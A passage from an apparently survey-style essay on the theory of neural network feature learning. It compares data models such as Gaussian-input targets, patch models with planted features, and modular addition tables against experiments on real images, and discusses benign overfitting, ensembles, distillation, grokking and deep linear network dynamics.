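over half the examples, after transforming the labels if necessary. The eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value is a first estimate of $u$, which further steps on the remaining data improve. The estimator relies heavily on the Gaussian assumption. In 1,000 dimensions, the squared length of a standard Gaussian input is 1,000 give or take 45. Photographs differ far more than this in contrast, even after whitening, so the leading eigenvector may well reflect contrast and have little to do with the label.

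Another way to find these directions is to train a network and look at how its output changes with its input. If the network has learned a function of $r$ directions, the average of $\nabla_x f\, \nabla_x f^\top$ over held-out inputs has only $r$ nonzero eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors span those directions. Reading the directions off the first-layer weights is riskier, because large singular values can belong to directions that are irrelevant to the target. Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, trained two-layer networks in one pass on Gaussian inputs with a known target. They examined the part of the weights orthogonal to the target's directions, which should be noise. In a network with 1,000 inputs and one hidden direction, the largest squared singular value of this part grew from at most about 4 at the start of training to about 63. In their simulations,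 the network did better on new data when they froze the directions of this part of the weights.

The estimated directions need to be tested on data that wasn't used to find them. A reader can split the training set in half, estimate $r$ directions from each half, and compare the two subspaces. For a single direction in 1,000 dimensions, two unrelated estimates have an overlap of about 0.03. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels shows how much agreement comes from the inputs alone, which can be considerable when a few directions have most of the variance. The reader can then train a new network on only the $r$ projections and gradually increase $r$. If the target depends on a few directions, the error on new examples should soon fall to that of a network trained on the full inputs and then level off. If the error keeps falling until $r$ is a large fraction of $d$, the assumption has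 failed.

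## Planted features mixed with noise

In the Gaussian theorems, the inputs are noise, and all the structure is in the rule that produces the labels. In photographs, the inputs also contain structure related to the label, such as the car in a picture labeled "car". Another family of data models therefore builds each input out of parts, some of which depend on the class.

### Well-separated clusters

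*Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data* (Li and Liang, 2018) uses an early version in which each class consists of $l$ clusters, as the digit 1 in MNIST comes in several writing styles. All inputs have length one, clusters from different classes are at least $\delta$ apart, and no cluster is wider than $\delta/(8l)$. Li and Liang considered Gaussian inputs and linear separability unrealistic.

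They proved that a wide two-layer ReLU network trained by stochastic gradient descent then has low error on new data. The number of examples needed is polynomial in $l$, $1/\delta$, the number of classes and the inverse of the permitted error, and does not depend on the number of input coordinates. As in the kernel regime, the proof relies on width. In a wide enough network, few neurons switch on or off for any given example during training, and no neuron needs to learn a feature.

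The limit on cluster width is severe for images. Pixel values are never negative, so two images of length one are at most 1.41 apart. With ten styles per digit, a cluster can be at most 0.018 wide, and any two images in the same style need a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. Li and Liang remark that the constant 8 can shrink to just above 1 with more examples, but the cosine similarity must still be about 0.99. If every training example is treated as its own cluster, the condition holds whenever examples from different classes differ, but $l$ then equals the number of examples, and the theorem shows only that a wide enough network can fit any labels.

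### One feature and one patch of noise

*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) puts the feature directly into the data. Each input has two patches of $d$ coordinates. One patch is $y\mu$, where $y = \pm1$ is the label and $\mu$ is a fixed feature vector. The other is a Gaussian noise vector $\xi$, independent of the label and orthogonal to $\mu$. The network applies each filter $w$ to both patches, passes the results through $\sigma(z) = \max(0,z)^q$ with $q > 2$, and adds them up. Half of the filters count towards the positive class and half towards the negative.

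Such a network can fit the training set by responding to $\mu$ or to the training noise vectors, but only responding to $\mu$ works on new examples. Gradient descent only adds multiples of $\mu$ and of the training noise vectors to a filter, so Cao and colleagues could follow training by tracking these multiples.

Let $a = w\cdot\mu$ be a filter's overlap with the feature and $b_i = w\cdot\xi_i$ its overlap with the noise in example $i$, an example from the filter's own class. While the network's outputs are still small, and leaving out constant factors, the overlaps grow at the rates

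$$\dot a \approx \|\mu\|^2\, a^{q-1}, \qquad \dot b_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\|\xi_i\|^2\, b_i^{q-1}.$$

The factor $1/n$ appears because every example contributes to the growth of $a$, but only example $i$ contains $\xi_i$. Both overlaps accelerate as they grow, so they stay tiny for a long time and then shoot up. From starting weights of size $\sigma_0$, the feature overlap takes off after a time proportional to $1/(\sigma_0^{q-2}\|\mu\|^q)$ and the noise overlaps after $n/(\sigma_0^{q-2}\|\xi\|^q)$. Dividing the noise time by the feature time gives

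$$n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q, \qquad \mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\xi\|}.$$

If this number is well above 1, the network learns the feature first. It soon fits the training examples, so the gradient shrinks and the noise overlaps stay small. If the number is well below 1, the network memorises the noise before it learns the feature. Cao and colleagues prove that training reaches a small loss on the training set in both cases, within a bounded number of steps. The loss on new data is also small in the first case, but stays above a constant in the second.

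For 1,000 examples and $q = 3$, the threshold signal-to-noise ratio is 0.1, where the feature is a tenth as long as the noise. In the simplified equations, at a ratio of 0.11, the feature overlap takes off after 75 per cent of the time the noise overlap would need, and by then the noise overlap has only quadrupled. At 0.09, the noise overlap takes off first, when the feature overlap has grown by a factor of 3.7. Lengthening $\mu$ by about a fifth, from a ratio of 0.09 to 0.11, switches the learned solution from memorising to using the feature. Staying at 0.09 but increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to somewhat more than 1,400 would do the same. A feature half as long needs eight times as many examples.

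The switch is less sharp in the theorem than in this calculation, because the theorem leaves constants and logarithms unspecified and does not cover a band around the threshold. That band may well include both 0.09 and 0.11. Below the band, training still fails, even though the feature remains in every example and a classifier that used it would never make a mistake.

The theorem also requires the number of coordinates, $d$, to be very large. For $q = 3$, $d$ must be at least of order $m^4n^4$, where $m$ is the number of filters per class and $n$ is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, $n^4$ alone is $10^{12}$, whereas a four-by-four patch of a colour photograph has 48 coordinates. This condition makes the noise vectors nearly orthogonal, so memorising one example hardly affects the others. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all work on benign overfitting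 in networks requires far more dimensions than examples, and that a fixed dimension is often more realistic.

### Other kinds of noise

Several papers have changed parts of this model. *Benign Overfitting for Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same decomposition for the ordinary ReLU, whose slope does not increase with the overlap, so neither overlap's growth accelerates in the same way. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) flips some of the labels and no longer requires the noise to be orthogonal to the feature. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) keeps the two patches but randomly perturbs the labels during training. It finds that this helps when the signal-to-noise ratio is low, so whether a network memorises depends on the training method as well as the data.

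In *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Xu and Chen (2025) argue that a low signal-to-noise ratio is common in datasets with many rare, atypical examples, where the theory predicts harmful memorising, yet large networks rarely fail in this way. They blame the assumption that noise has the same distribution in every class. When they let the distribution differ between classes, the network can use the noise to classify atypical examples better. Their explanation is plausible, although the theory also differs from practice in its number of coordinates and its activation function.

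In photographs, noise often affects the whole image rather than certain patches. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) studies this case by replacing random pixels with noise or by mixing noise into every pixel. In this setting, networks trained on heavily corrupted inputs end up comparing an input with the class averages. This solution differs from a filter that picks out one patch, so both the location and the strength of the noise matter.

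### Several features per class

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, used a patch model they call multi-view, in which a class can have several features and any of them may be enough to recognise it, as wheels, headlights or windows may be for a car. They wanted to explain why an ensemble, here the average of several networks' outputs, is more accurate than any of its members, even when the members differ only in their random starting weights.

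Their introductory example has two classes, each with two features. Eighty per cent of the data points contain both features of their class, 10 per cent contain only the first, and 10 per cent contain only the second. Every data point also contains a weak trace of a feature from the wrong class, such as a headlight that looks a little like a cat's eye.

A network first learns one feature of each class, and its starting weights determine which one. It then classifies 90 per cent of the examples correctly, and these stop contributing to the gradient. The remaining examples are too few for it to learn the missing features, so it memorises their noise. Training accuracy reaches 100 per cent, but accuracy on new data stays at 90 per cent.

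Another network may learn the other features. A small ensemble will usually contain a network for each feature and can classify everything correctly. Distillation trains a single new network to match the ensemble's output probabilities. If a car image contains a trace of a cat feature, the ensemble gives the cat class a small score. The new network can only reproduce this score if it learns that feature too, even though it already classifies the car correctly. In self-distillation, the new network matches a single network with the same architecture and learns that network's features in addition to its own.

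The general theorem covers $k$ classes with two features each, for large $k$. If a share $p$ of the examples lack a full-strength version of one feature, the test error is close to $p/2$ for a single network, at most $0.26p$ after self-distillation, and at most $0.001p$ for an ensemble or a network distilled from one. The self-distillation result also requires the two features of a class to be about equally strong.

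How many features the network learns depends on how often they occur together. Zhang and colleagues proved that the stable rank of the filters approaches $2K$ when each class has $K$ features. They draw the feature in each informative patch independently. If an image has only one such patch, it contains only one feature. The network then cannot classify the image by any other feature, and it learns all of them. Allen-Zhu and Li's network learns only about half of the features because most of its examples contain both features of their class.

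Zhang and colleagues give their features length one and allow noise patches of length up to about $n^{1/q}$, which is again the condition $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q \ge 1$, up to logarithms. For 1,000 examples and $q = 3$, the noise can be about ten times as long as the features. But the stable rank of the data is guaranteed to stay near $2K$ only while the noise is shorter than about the length of a feature.

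*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) assumes that some features are easy to learn and others are hard. A dog's tail, for instance, may be harder to learn than its face because it is small or appears in fewer images. Some examples contain only one of the two kinds.

### Tests on images

Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs with 100 classes. The table gives the percentage test accuracy on CIFAR-100 for three of their architectures.

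| Architecture | Single network | Self-distilled | Distilled from the ensemble | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7 | 73.1 | 73.7 | 76.9 |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.5 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 84.7 |

The ensemble's advantage does not come from its size. Training the sum of ten ResNet-28-2 networks as one large network reached only 73.2 per cent accuracy. With kernel versions of the networks, by contrast, training the sum did better than averaging separately trained ones.

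The order of the columns agrees with the theorem, but the sizes of the gains do not match it well. With two equal features per class, self-distillation should achieve half of the ensemble's gain, and distillation from the ensemble should achieve all of it. Across the six architectures tested on CIFAR-100, self-distillation achieved 29 to 70 per cent of the ensemble's gain, and distillation from the ensemble achieved 40 to 84 per cent. More features per class, or unequal ones, would change the predicted share for self-distillation, but nobody has counted the features in CIFAR-100.

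Allen-Zhu and Li also tested for multiple views inside a network. They took the 64-channel output of a middle layer of a trained ResNet-28-2 and trained eight new networks on eight channels each. The accuracy of single networks fell from 76.1 to 69.2 per cent, but that of the ensemble fell only from 79.6 to 78.2. They regard this as strong evidence for multiple views. However, the eight networks together still receive all 64 channels, so a good ensemble is not surprising. A more informative comparison is with networks in the same experiment that each received all the channels averaged in groups of eight. Single networks did about as well, at 68.9 per cent, but their ensemble reached only 72.9, so different channels evidently carry complementary information. But those channels came from a network trained on the labels, so the result does not show that the photographs themselves contain several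 sufficient features.

As a control, they trained networks on Gaussian inputs with labels from small random networks, and found that ensembles did not help. But here they compared each ensemble with the best of its ten members, whereas on CIFAR they compared it with the average member. Individual accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1 point, so the best of ten would typically be 0.8 to 1.5 points above the average. The ensembles may therefore have improved on the average network by about a point, which is still far less than the three to five points on CIFAR-100.

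In *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) tested whether repeating self-distillation keeps improving accuracy, as it should if each round adds a new network's features to the old ones. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18's accuracy rose from 95.57 per cent to 95.84 after one round, then fell to 95.60 after the second and 95.59 after the third. Accuracy rose in all three rounds in only two of their twelve settings. They conclude that the multi-view account may not be sufficient.

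The test is weaker than it looks because the theory predicts shrinking gains. With two equal features per class, each round halves the remaining error from missing features. After a first gain of 0.27 points, the next two would be about 0.13 and 0.07 points, while accuracy varied by around 0.1 points between runs. Allen-Zhu and Li had also reported that further rounds add very little. But the theory does not predict that accuracy would fall almost back to where it started.

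Pham and colleagues propose instead that self-distillation finds flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. Their measurements on CIFAR support this. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, one round of self-distillation raised accuracy from 95.2 to 95.9 per cent, even though the minimum was sharper by both of their measures. Flatness therefore does not explain every gain either.

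Later work often presents the multi-view assumption as confirmed. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (2024) says its results confirm that each class has several independent features. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) supports the assumption with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions that a network's score depends on. Grad-CAM can show that a network uses the tail of an aircraft, but not that the tail alone is enough to classify the image.

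*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) gives more indirect evidence. It trains networks on small ImageNet images and then fits a linear classifier to their features on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 0.298 for ordinary ensembles and 0.357 for ensembles trained to have dissimilar internal features. This suggests that different networks can learn different useful features, and that random starting weights alone leave some of these features unlearned, whereas in Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem a few random starts are enough.

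Zhang and colleagues also used real images, from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST, they kept only 20 principal components and surrounded each image with patches of artificial noise. As the noise grew, the rank of the data rose sharply, while the rank of the trained filters stayed near that of the clean images. Because they gave the images a low rank and added the noise themselves, this tests whether the theorem's conclusion still holds with more realistic features, not whether natural images have this structure.

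### What counts as a feature

A weakness of all these patch models is that the theorist writes the feature into the data. The theorems show when training finds $\mu$, but not how to identify $\mu$ in a set of photographs. If most of the cows in a training set stand on grass, the grass depends on the label and so counts as signal, although a person would call it background. Without a way to divide photographs into signal and noise, nobody can compute their signal-to-noise ratio and compare it with the threshold. Xu and Chen's result shows how important this division is, since part of what was noise in the earlier model turns out to be useful.

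Defenders reply that the model is a simplified version of real data. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that the informative parts of an image are usually in a few patches and that most of the others are irrelevant to its class. In their model, features can appear in any patches, and linear classifiers cannot learn the resulting data. They add that the patches need not be pixels, because the input can be the output of an earlier layer. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* likewise treats its two patches as the smallest version of data that mix relevant and irrelevant features.

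This is a reasonable defence of the mechanism. The multi-view theorem predicts that networks with different starting weights will learn different features, and researchers can test this without knowing the features in advance. The appeal to earlier layers is less convincing, because training produced those layers too, so the theorem would assume that much of the feature learning has already happened. Explaining how layers build features out of simpler ones requires a different data model, such as a hierarchical one.

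A reader can test the threshold on real photographs by giving them random labels, overwriting one patch of each with a fixed pattern multiplied by the label, and training a convolutional network until it fits every example. Accuracy on new photographs treated the same way should jump from chance to nearly perfect as the pattern gets stronger, and the jump should happen at a weaker pattern when there are more training examples. If accuracy rises gradually, or the jump stays at the same pattern strength with more examples, the theorem does not carry over to the noise in real photographs.

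To test the multi-view assumption, one can train ten networks from different starting weights on images with labelled parts, and then cover one part, such as the wheels, in new pictures of cars. If cars have two equally strong features and wheels are one of them, about half of the networks should fail on most of these pictures and the rest should hardly be affected. If all ten lose a similar amount of accuracy, the networks do not differ in which feature they learned, though the theorem predicts that they should.

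## Testing a theorem on tasks whose data are known exactly

The data in an arithmetic task are known exactly, whereas nobody can point to the features that a patch model assumes in a set of photographs. In addition modulo a prime $p$, the inputs are pairs $(a, b)$ of integers from 0 to $p-1$, and the label is the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. All $p^2$ pairs can be listed. The theorem's data assumptions then hold by construction, so if a trained network differs from the prediction, the cause must lie in the theorem or in the training.

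### The prediction for modular addition

Neel Nanda and colleagues had taken apart a small network trained on modular addition and found that it turned numbers into waves. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, set out to explain why training arrives at this method. Their network has one hidden layer and squares the input of each neuron:

$$f(a,b) = \sum_{i=1}^m \big(u_i(a)+v_i(b)\big)^2\, w_i.$$

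Each neuron has a separate weight $u_i(a)$ for every possible first number $a$, $v_i(b)$ for every possible second number $b$ and $w_i(c)$ for every possible answer $c$. This encoding contains no information about the order of the numbers, such as that 3 comes after 2. The network outputs $p$ scores, one for each possible answer, and its answer is the one with the highest score.

The margin of an entry is the score of the correct answer minus the highest wrong score, and the margin of the table is the smallest of these over all $p^2$ entries. To normalise it, Morwani and colleagues use the norm

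$$\|\theta\|_{2,3} = \Big(\sum_i \big(\|u_i\|^2+\|v_i\|^2+\|w_i\|^2\big)^{3/2}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

They prove that with $m \ge 4(p-1)$ neurons the largest possible margin is

$$\gamma^* = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{27}}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt p\,(p-1)},$$

and that in every network with this margin, each active neuron has the form

$$u(a) = \lambda\cos\!\big(\alpha + \tfrac{2\pi\zeta a}{p}\big),\quad v(b) = \lambda\cos\!\big(\beta + \tfrac{2\pi\zeta b}{p}\big),\quad w(c) = \lambda\cos\!\big(\alpha+\beta + \tfrac{2\pi\zeta c}{p}\big).$$

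These waves are called Fourier features. Each neuron has a single frequency $\zeta$, and every frequency from 1 to $(p-1)/2$ occurs in at least one neuron.

The proof works because of the unusual $L_{2,3}$ norm. Replacing a neuron with two copies, each with its weights multiplied by $2^{-1/3}$, changes neither the network's function nor its $L_{2,3}$ norm, but raises the sum of squared weights by 26 per cent. The proof relies on being able to combine neurons in any proportion, so the theorem does not cover ordinary weight decay, which penalises the sum of squares.

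### Why symmetry leads to waves

Which entry of the table is worst depends on the network, so the margin is hard to maximise directly. But adding 1 to every first number and to every answer gives the same table back, so no entry is special. Morwani and colleagues therefore replace the worst entry by the average over all entries, and the highest wrong score by the average wrong score. These replacements never lower the margin, so an upper limit on the averaged margin is also an upper limit on the real one.

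The averaged margin is a sum over neurons, and each neuron contributes

$$\frac{4}{p^2(p-1)}\sum_{\zeta=1}^{(p-1)/2}\mathrm{Re}\big(\hat u_\zeta\,\hat v_\zeta\,\overline{\hat w_\zeta}\big),$$

where the complex number $\hat u_\zeta$ gives the strength and phase of frequency $\zeta$ in $u$, the bar denotes the complex conjugate and $\mathrm{Re}$ the real part. If the phases match, each frequency contributes a product of three amplitudes, while the norm limits the sum of their squares. A neuron that divides its squared weight equally between two frequencies therefore contributes only 71 per cent as much as a neuron that concentrates on one.

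The last step is to find a network for which the averages equal the worst cases. Eight neurons of frequency $\zeta$ can together produce the score $\cos(2\pi\zeta(a+b-c)/p)$ for each answer $c$. Over all frequencies, these scores sum to $(p-1)/2$ for the correct answer and $-1/2$ for every wrong one. All entries then have the same margin and all wrong answers have the same score, so the network reaches the limit.

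With $p=5$ there are only two frequencies. Frequency 1 gives the correct answer a score of 1, its two neighbours 0.31, and the other two answers −0.81. Frequency 2 also gives the correct answer 1, but it gives the neighbours −0.81 and the other two 0.31. The two scores sum to 2 for the correct answer and −0.5 for each of the other four.

A network using either frequency alone would answer every question correctly. A memorising network that Morwani and colleagues describe would too. It has two neurons for each entry, which respond only when both numbers match. The next table compares the margins of the three networks, with the memorising neurons at their best scale.

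| Network | Neurons | Share of $\gamma^*$, $p=5$ | Share of $\gamma^*$, $p=71$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves of all frequencies | $4(p-1)$ | 100% | 100% |
| Waves of one frequency | 8 | 55% | 0.4% |
| Memorised entries | $2p^2$ | 51% | 17% |

For $p=71$, memorising gives a margin about 40 times as large as a single wave does, so a larger margin does not always indicate a more economical method.

### How trained networks compared

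Morwani and colleagues trained 500 neurons on the full table for $p=71$, where the theorem requires at least 280. They used gradient descent with a small $L_{2,3}$ penalty for 40,000 steps, and doubled the step size ten times to make up for the shrinking gradient. The margin approached the predicted maximum. Almost all the power in each neuron's input weights was at one frequency, and the neurons were spread nearly evenly over the frequencies. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks with the ordinary squared penalty, but in one such network about 90 per cent of a typical neuron's power was at one frequency.

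An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues shows that as the penalty shrinks, the margin of the best solution approaches the maximum. It does not show that gradient descent finds the best solution, and the general margin theorem for deep networks guarantees only a stationary point. The experiment indicates that gradient descent does find the best solution for networks of this size.

The same method of proof works for sparse parity, in which the label is the product of $k$ out of $n$ inputs that are each $+1$ or $-1$. With the activation $z^k$ and at least $2^{k-1}$ neurons, every active neuron in a maximum-margin network has weights of equal size on the $k$ relevant inputs and zero on the rest. Networks trained with $n=10$ and $k=4$ had this form. The theorem describes only the end of training, which can take a very long time to reach because a parity of $k$ inputs has leap $k$.

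Morwani and colleagues also treated groups, which are sets of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Given two reorderings, the network must find the single reordering that has the same effect as applying them in succession. Irreducible representations take the place of waves. A representation assigns a matrix to each operation so that combining operations corresponds to multiplying matrices, and it is irreducible if it does not split into smaller blocks. In a maximum-margin network, each neuron uses only one irreducible representation. A trained network of 2,000 neurons again approached the predicted margin. The full theorem requires a numerical condition on the group, which holds for reorderings of three, four and five objects. For groups that do not meet it, each neuron still uses one representation, but some representations may be missing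 from the network.

*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to sums of $k$ numbers. The required width is $2^{2k-2}(p-1)$, which is 2,944 neurons for four numbers modulo 47. A network of exactly this width, trained on half of the 4.9 million entries, still learned single-frequency neurons that together covered all frequencies. Since the theorem assumes the full table, this result on half of it is evidence for the approximation link.

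### Training on part of the table

The symmetry argument requires the training data to include every entry. If some are missing, the network can increase its margin on the rest by reducing its margin on the missing ones.

The memorising network shows how far this can go. With $n$ training entries it needs only $2n$ neurons, and its margin is $0.385/n$. The full-table solution keeps the margin $\gamma^*$ on any subset. Memorising therefore has the larger margin when

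$$n < \sqrt{2p}\,(p-1),$$

which for $p=71$ is 834 of the 5,041 entries. With fewer than that, the full-table waves cannot be the maximum-margin solution.

An uneven sample is less of a problem than an incomplete one, because repeating some entries does not change the maximum-margin solution as long as every entry occurs at least once. The overall margin depends only on the entry with the smallest margin. However, random sampling takes many draws to cover the whole table, about 46,000 on average for $p=71$ if the draws are uniform, and more if some entries are rare.

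*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies how many entries of the addition table a network needs to predict the rest. In the kernel regime, it needs a fixed fraction of the table, however large $p$ is. A kernel method fixes how similar any two inputs are before it sees any data, when it has no way to distinguish the addition table from one with its rows, columns and answers renamed. It would therefore have to learn all the renamed tables equally well, which it can't do from few examples. This bound concerns squared error, and Mohamadi and colleagues point out that a large squared error need not mean many wrong answers.

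Outside the kernel regime, they prove that about $p^{5/3}$ entries are enough if the network has nearly the largest possible margin relative to its largest weight. For $p=71$, that is about 1,200 entries, ignoring constants and logarithms. They use the largest weight as the norm because other work connects this norm with Adam.

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, obtained a smaller number by studying training directly. In one phase of training, each hidden neuron follows gradient ascent on an energy function that measures how much its total response differs between the correct answers. On the full table, with squared activations, every local maximum of this function is a single-frequency wave. Tian proves that these maxima remain on a uniform random sample of order $p\log p$ entries. In his experiments, the fraction of the table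 that networks needed to generalise fell roughly as $(\log p)/p$, which matches this sample size.

Even when maxima survive, training may not reach them. Tian trained on 20 per cent of the table for $p=127$ and found that Adam learned waves at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but at 0.005 it reached a solution that failed on new entries. The data were the same, so sample size alone doesn't determine the learned solution.

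Tian also has a result for an extremely uneven sample, in which all the examples have the same answer and some pairs are more common than others. A neuron's best solution is then to memorise. With squared activations, the neuron responds only to the most common pair, and with ReLUs it spreads its weights over several. But a network that always gave that answer would also fit these data, so the result helps little with milder imbalances. If a sample omits some entries and overrepresents others, none of these theorems identifies the learned solution.

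### How the waves arise, and why they arise late

Networks trained on part of a table often fit the training entries quickly but start to predict the rest correctly only much later, and rather suddenly. This delay is called grokking. Mohamadi and colleagues explain it as a late exit from the kernel regime. In their runs, the network's kernel barely changed until the network had fitted the training entries, then changed a great deal. Very small starting weights removed the delay but slowed training.

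Tian's account is similar but follows individual neurons. The output layer first fits the labels using the random responses of the hidden neurons. Weight decay keeps this fit from being perfect, and the remaining error gives each hidden neuron a gradient that climbs the energy function. Later, interactions between neurons push similar ones apart and shift the gradient toward frequencies still missing. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also divides grokking into three stages, and finds that weight decay removes unneeded frequencies from a wave pattern already present in distorted form.

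Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the waves from the data without assuming them. Fix the first number $x$ and record how often each second number occurs with each answer. For addition, this gives a matrix that shifts every number by $x$. All these shift matrices have the same eigenvectors, which are the Fourier waves, and so while the weights are small each frequency $r$ evolves on its own:

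$$\frac{d\hat u_r}{dt} \approx C\,\hat w_r\,\overline{\hat v_r} - \lambda\,\hat u_r,$$

with similar equations for $\hat v_r$ and $\hat w_r$. Here $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $C$ is a constant. Growth accelerates, as it did for the overlaps in the patch model, so a frequency with a small early lead comes to dominate the neuron. If all three amplitudes equal $r_0$ and their phases match, they grow only when $r_0 > \lambda/C$, so weight decay eliminates neurons that start too weak.

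This method can predict features for a new table before training. For the bitwise operation XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, the shared eigenvectors are Hadamard patterns, whose values are equal in size and either positive or negative. Wang and colleagues found such patterns in trained networks. They also simulated their simplified equations for $p=7$. About half of the 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and 93 per cent of those had the same dominant frequency as in the actual network.

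When entries are missing or labels are random, the equations gain an error term with mean zero and variance proportional to $(1-\rho+\alpha)/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of the table used and $\alpha$ is the fraction of random labels. This factor is 0.375 when 80 per cent of the table is used and a tenth of the labels are random, and 4 when 20 per cent is used with no random labels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may not hold throughout training.

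They trained networks on the first of these mixtures with $p=113$ at four levels of weight decay, and the same dataset again led to different outcomes. Without weight decay, the network fitted every label, including the random ones, and got almost no new entries right. At $10^{-4}$ it fitted nearly all the labels and also generalised. At $5\times10^{-4}$ it generalised without fitting the random labels, and at $10^{-3}$ training failed.

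The length of the delay also depends on such settings. *A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) relates the delay to the learning rate, batch size and regularisation, and reports that 16-bit arithmetic can make training unstable. Li and colleagues found that grokking weakened as the number of summands grew from two to five. But they also lowered the modulus from 97 to 5, to keep the tables similar in size, so the number of summands may not be the cause.

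### From tables to natural data

These experiments are good evidence for the theorem link, since networks trained on the assumed data approach the stated solution. The runs with ReLUs, half a table or random labels also support the approximation link. None of the experiments provides evidence that any natural dataset has the required property. Photographs and sentences do not come as a complete table, and no known symmetry makes all of them equivalent.

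Even finding the waves depends on knowing the rule. If someone secretly renamed the numbers, training would go just as well, but the weights plotted in the new order would look like noise. A wave or a circle in a network also does not prove that the network learned a group operation. Language models, for instance, arrange the months in a circle, which can have a different cause.

A reader can repeat the test with $p=31$, which gives 961 entries, a minimum width of 120 and a largest margin of 0.00163. After training on the full table with a small $L_{2,3}$ penalty, the normalised margin should approach this value from below, and nearly all of each neuron's power should be at one frequency. As a control, the reader can shuffle the answers among the entries, which should make this concentration disappear. The reader can also remove some entries and train again. No network can exceed 0.00163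 on the full table, so a higher margin on the remaining entries proves that the network's solution relies on the gaps and is not the full-table solution.

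## Predicting learning from a measured covariance matrix

Anyone with a set of photographs can compute its covariance, even though nobody can list every possible photograph as one can list the entries of an addition table. For deep linear networks and kernel regression, the covariance and some facts about the labels are enough to predict much about training. For kernel regression, researchers have compared such predictions with results on real images.

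### Modes in a deep linear network

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in sequence, so a two-layer one computes $f(x) = W_2W_1x$. It can represent only linear functions, but its loss is not convex in the weights because the layers multiply each other. Training shows the long plateaus and sudden drops in loss that also occur in nonlinear networks.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations under two assumptions. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the inputs and $\Sigma_{yx}$ the average of $y\,x^\top$, the correlation between outputs and inputs. Gradient flow on the squared error gives

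$$\tau\dot W_1 = W_2^\top(\Sigma_{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma), \qquad \tau\dot W_2 = (\Sigma_{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma)\,W_1^\top,$$

where $\tau$ sets the unit of time. Saxe and colleagues first assume whitened inputs, so that $\Sigma$ is the identity and $\Sigma_{yx}$ contains everything that matters about the data. Its singular value decomposition splits it into modes, each of which links one input direction to one output direction with a strength $s$, the singular value. They also assume that the initial weights carry each mode through its own hidden direction, at right angles to the others. The modes then never interact, and the strength $u$ that the network has learned for a mode follows

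$$\tau\dot u = 2u(s-u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/u_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st/\tau}}.$$

This is an S-shaped curve, and its rise time is proportional to $1/s$, apart from a logarithmic factor. If two modes of strength 3 and 1 both start at $10^{-6}$, the stronger is half learned at $t = 2.5\tau$, when the weaker has reached only 0.014 per cent of its final value. The weaker is half learned at $6.9\tau$. A network with fewer hidden neurons than modes learns only the strongest ones.

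The assumption about the initial weights is mild. Other starting points add terms to the equations through which the modes compete for hidden neurons, but in simulations, networks that started from small random weights still followed the formula closely. A network with tanh units did too on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this result probably depends on the problem.

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, explain why small random starting weights work so well. With one output and whitened inputs, both layers grow along the correlation from the start and line up with it after a time of about $1/s$. The loss begins to fall only after about $(1/s)\log(s/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the starting weights, so smaller starting weights leave more time for the alignment. They call this silent alignment. Afterwards the network's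 kernel grows in scale but keeps its shape, and the final function is a kernel regression with the final kernel. A two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of the digits 0 and 1 had aligned by about time 50, and its loss began to fall at about time 300.

### Without whitening

The assumption about the inputs matters more. If the input covariance $\Sigma$ is not the identity, training depends on both $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma_{yx}$, and usually no single set of directions diagonalizes both. Atanasov and colleagues found that silent alignment weakens on unwhitened images because the kernel keeps changing shape while the loss falls.

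Whitening the images first can remove the similarities between them. Atanasov and colleagues also whitened 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, fewer than the number of coordinates in each image. Whitening so few images puts them at right angles to each other, or nearly so. Two similar photographs of a car are then no more alike than a photograph of a car and one of a frog, so this experiment provides little evidence about networks trained on the original images.

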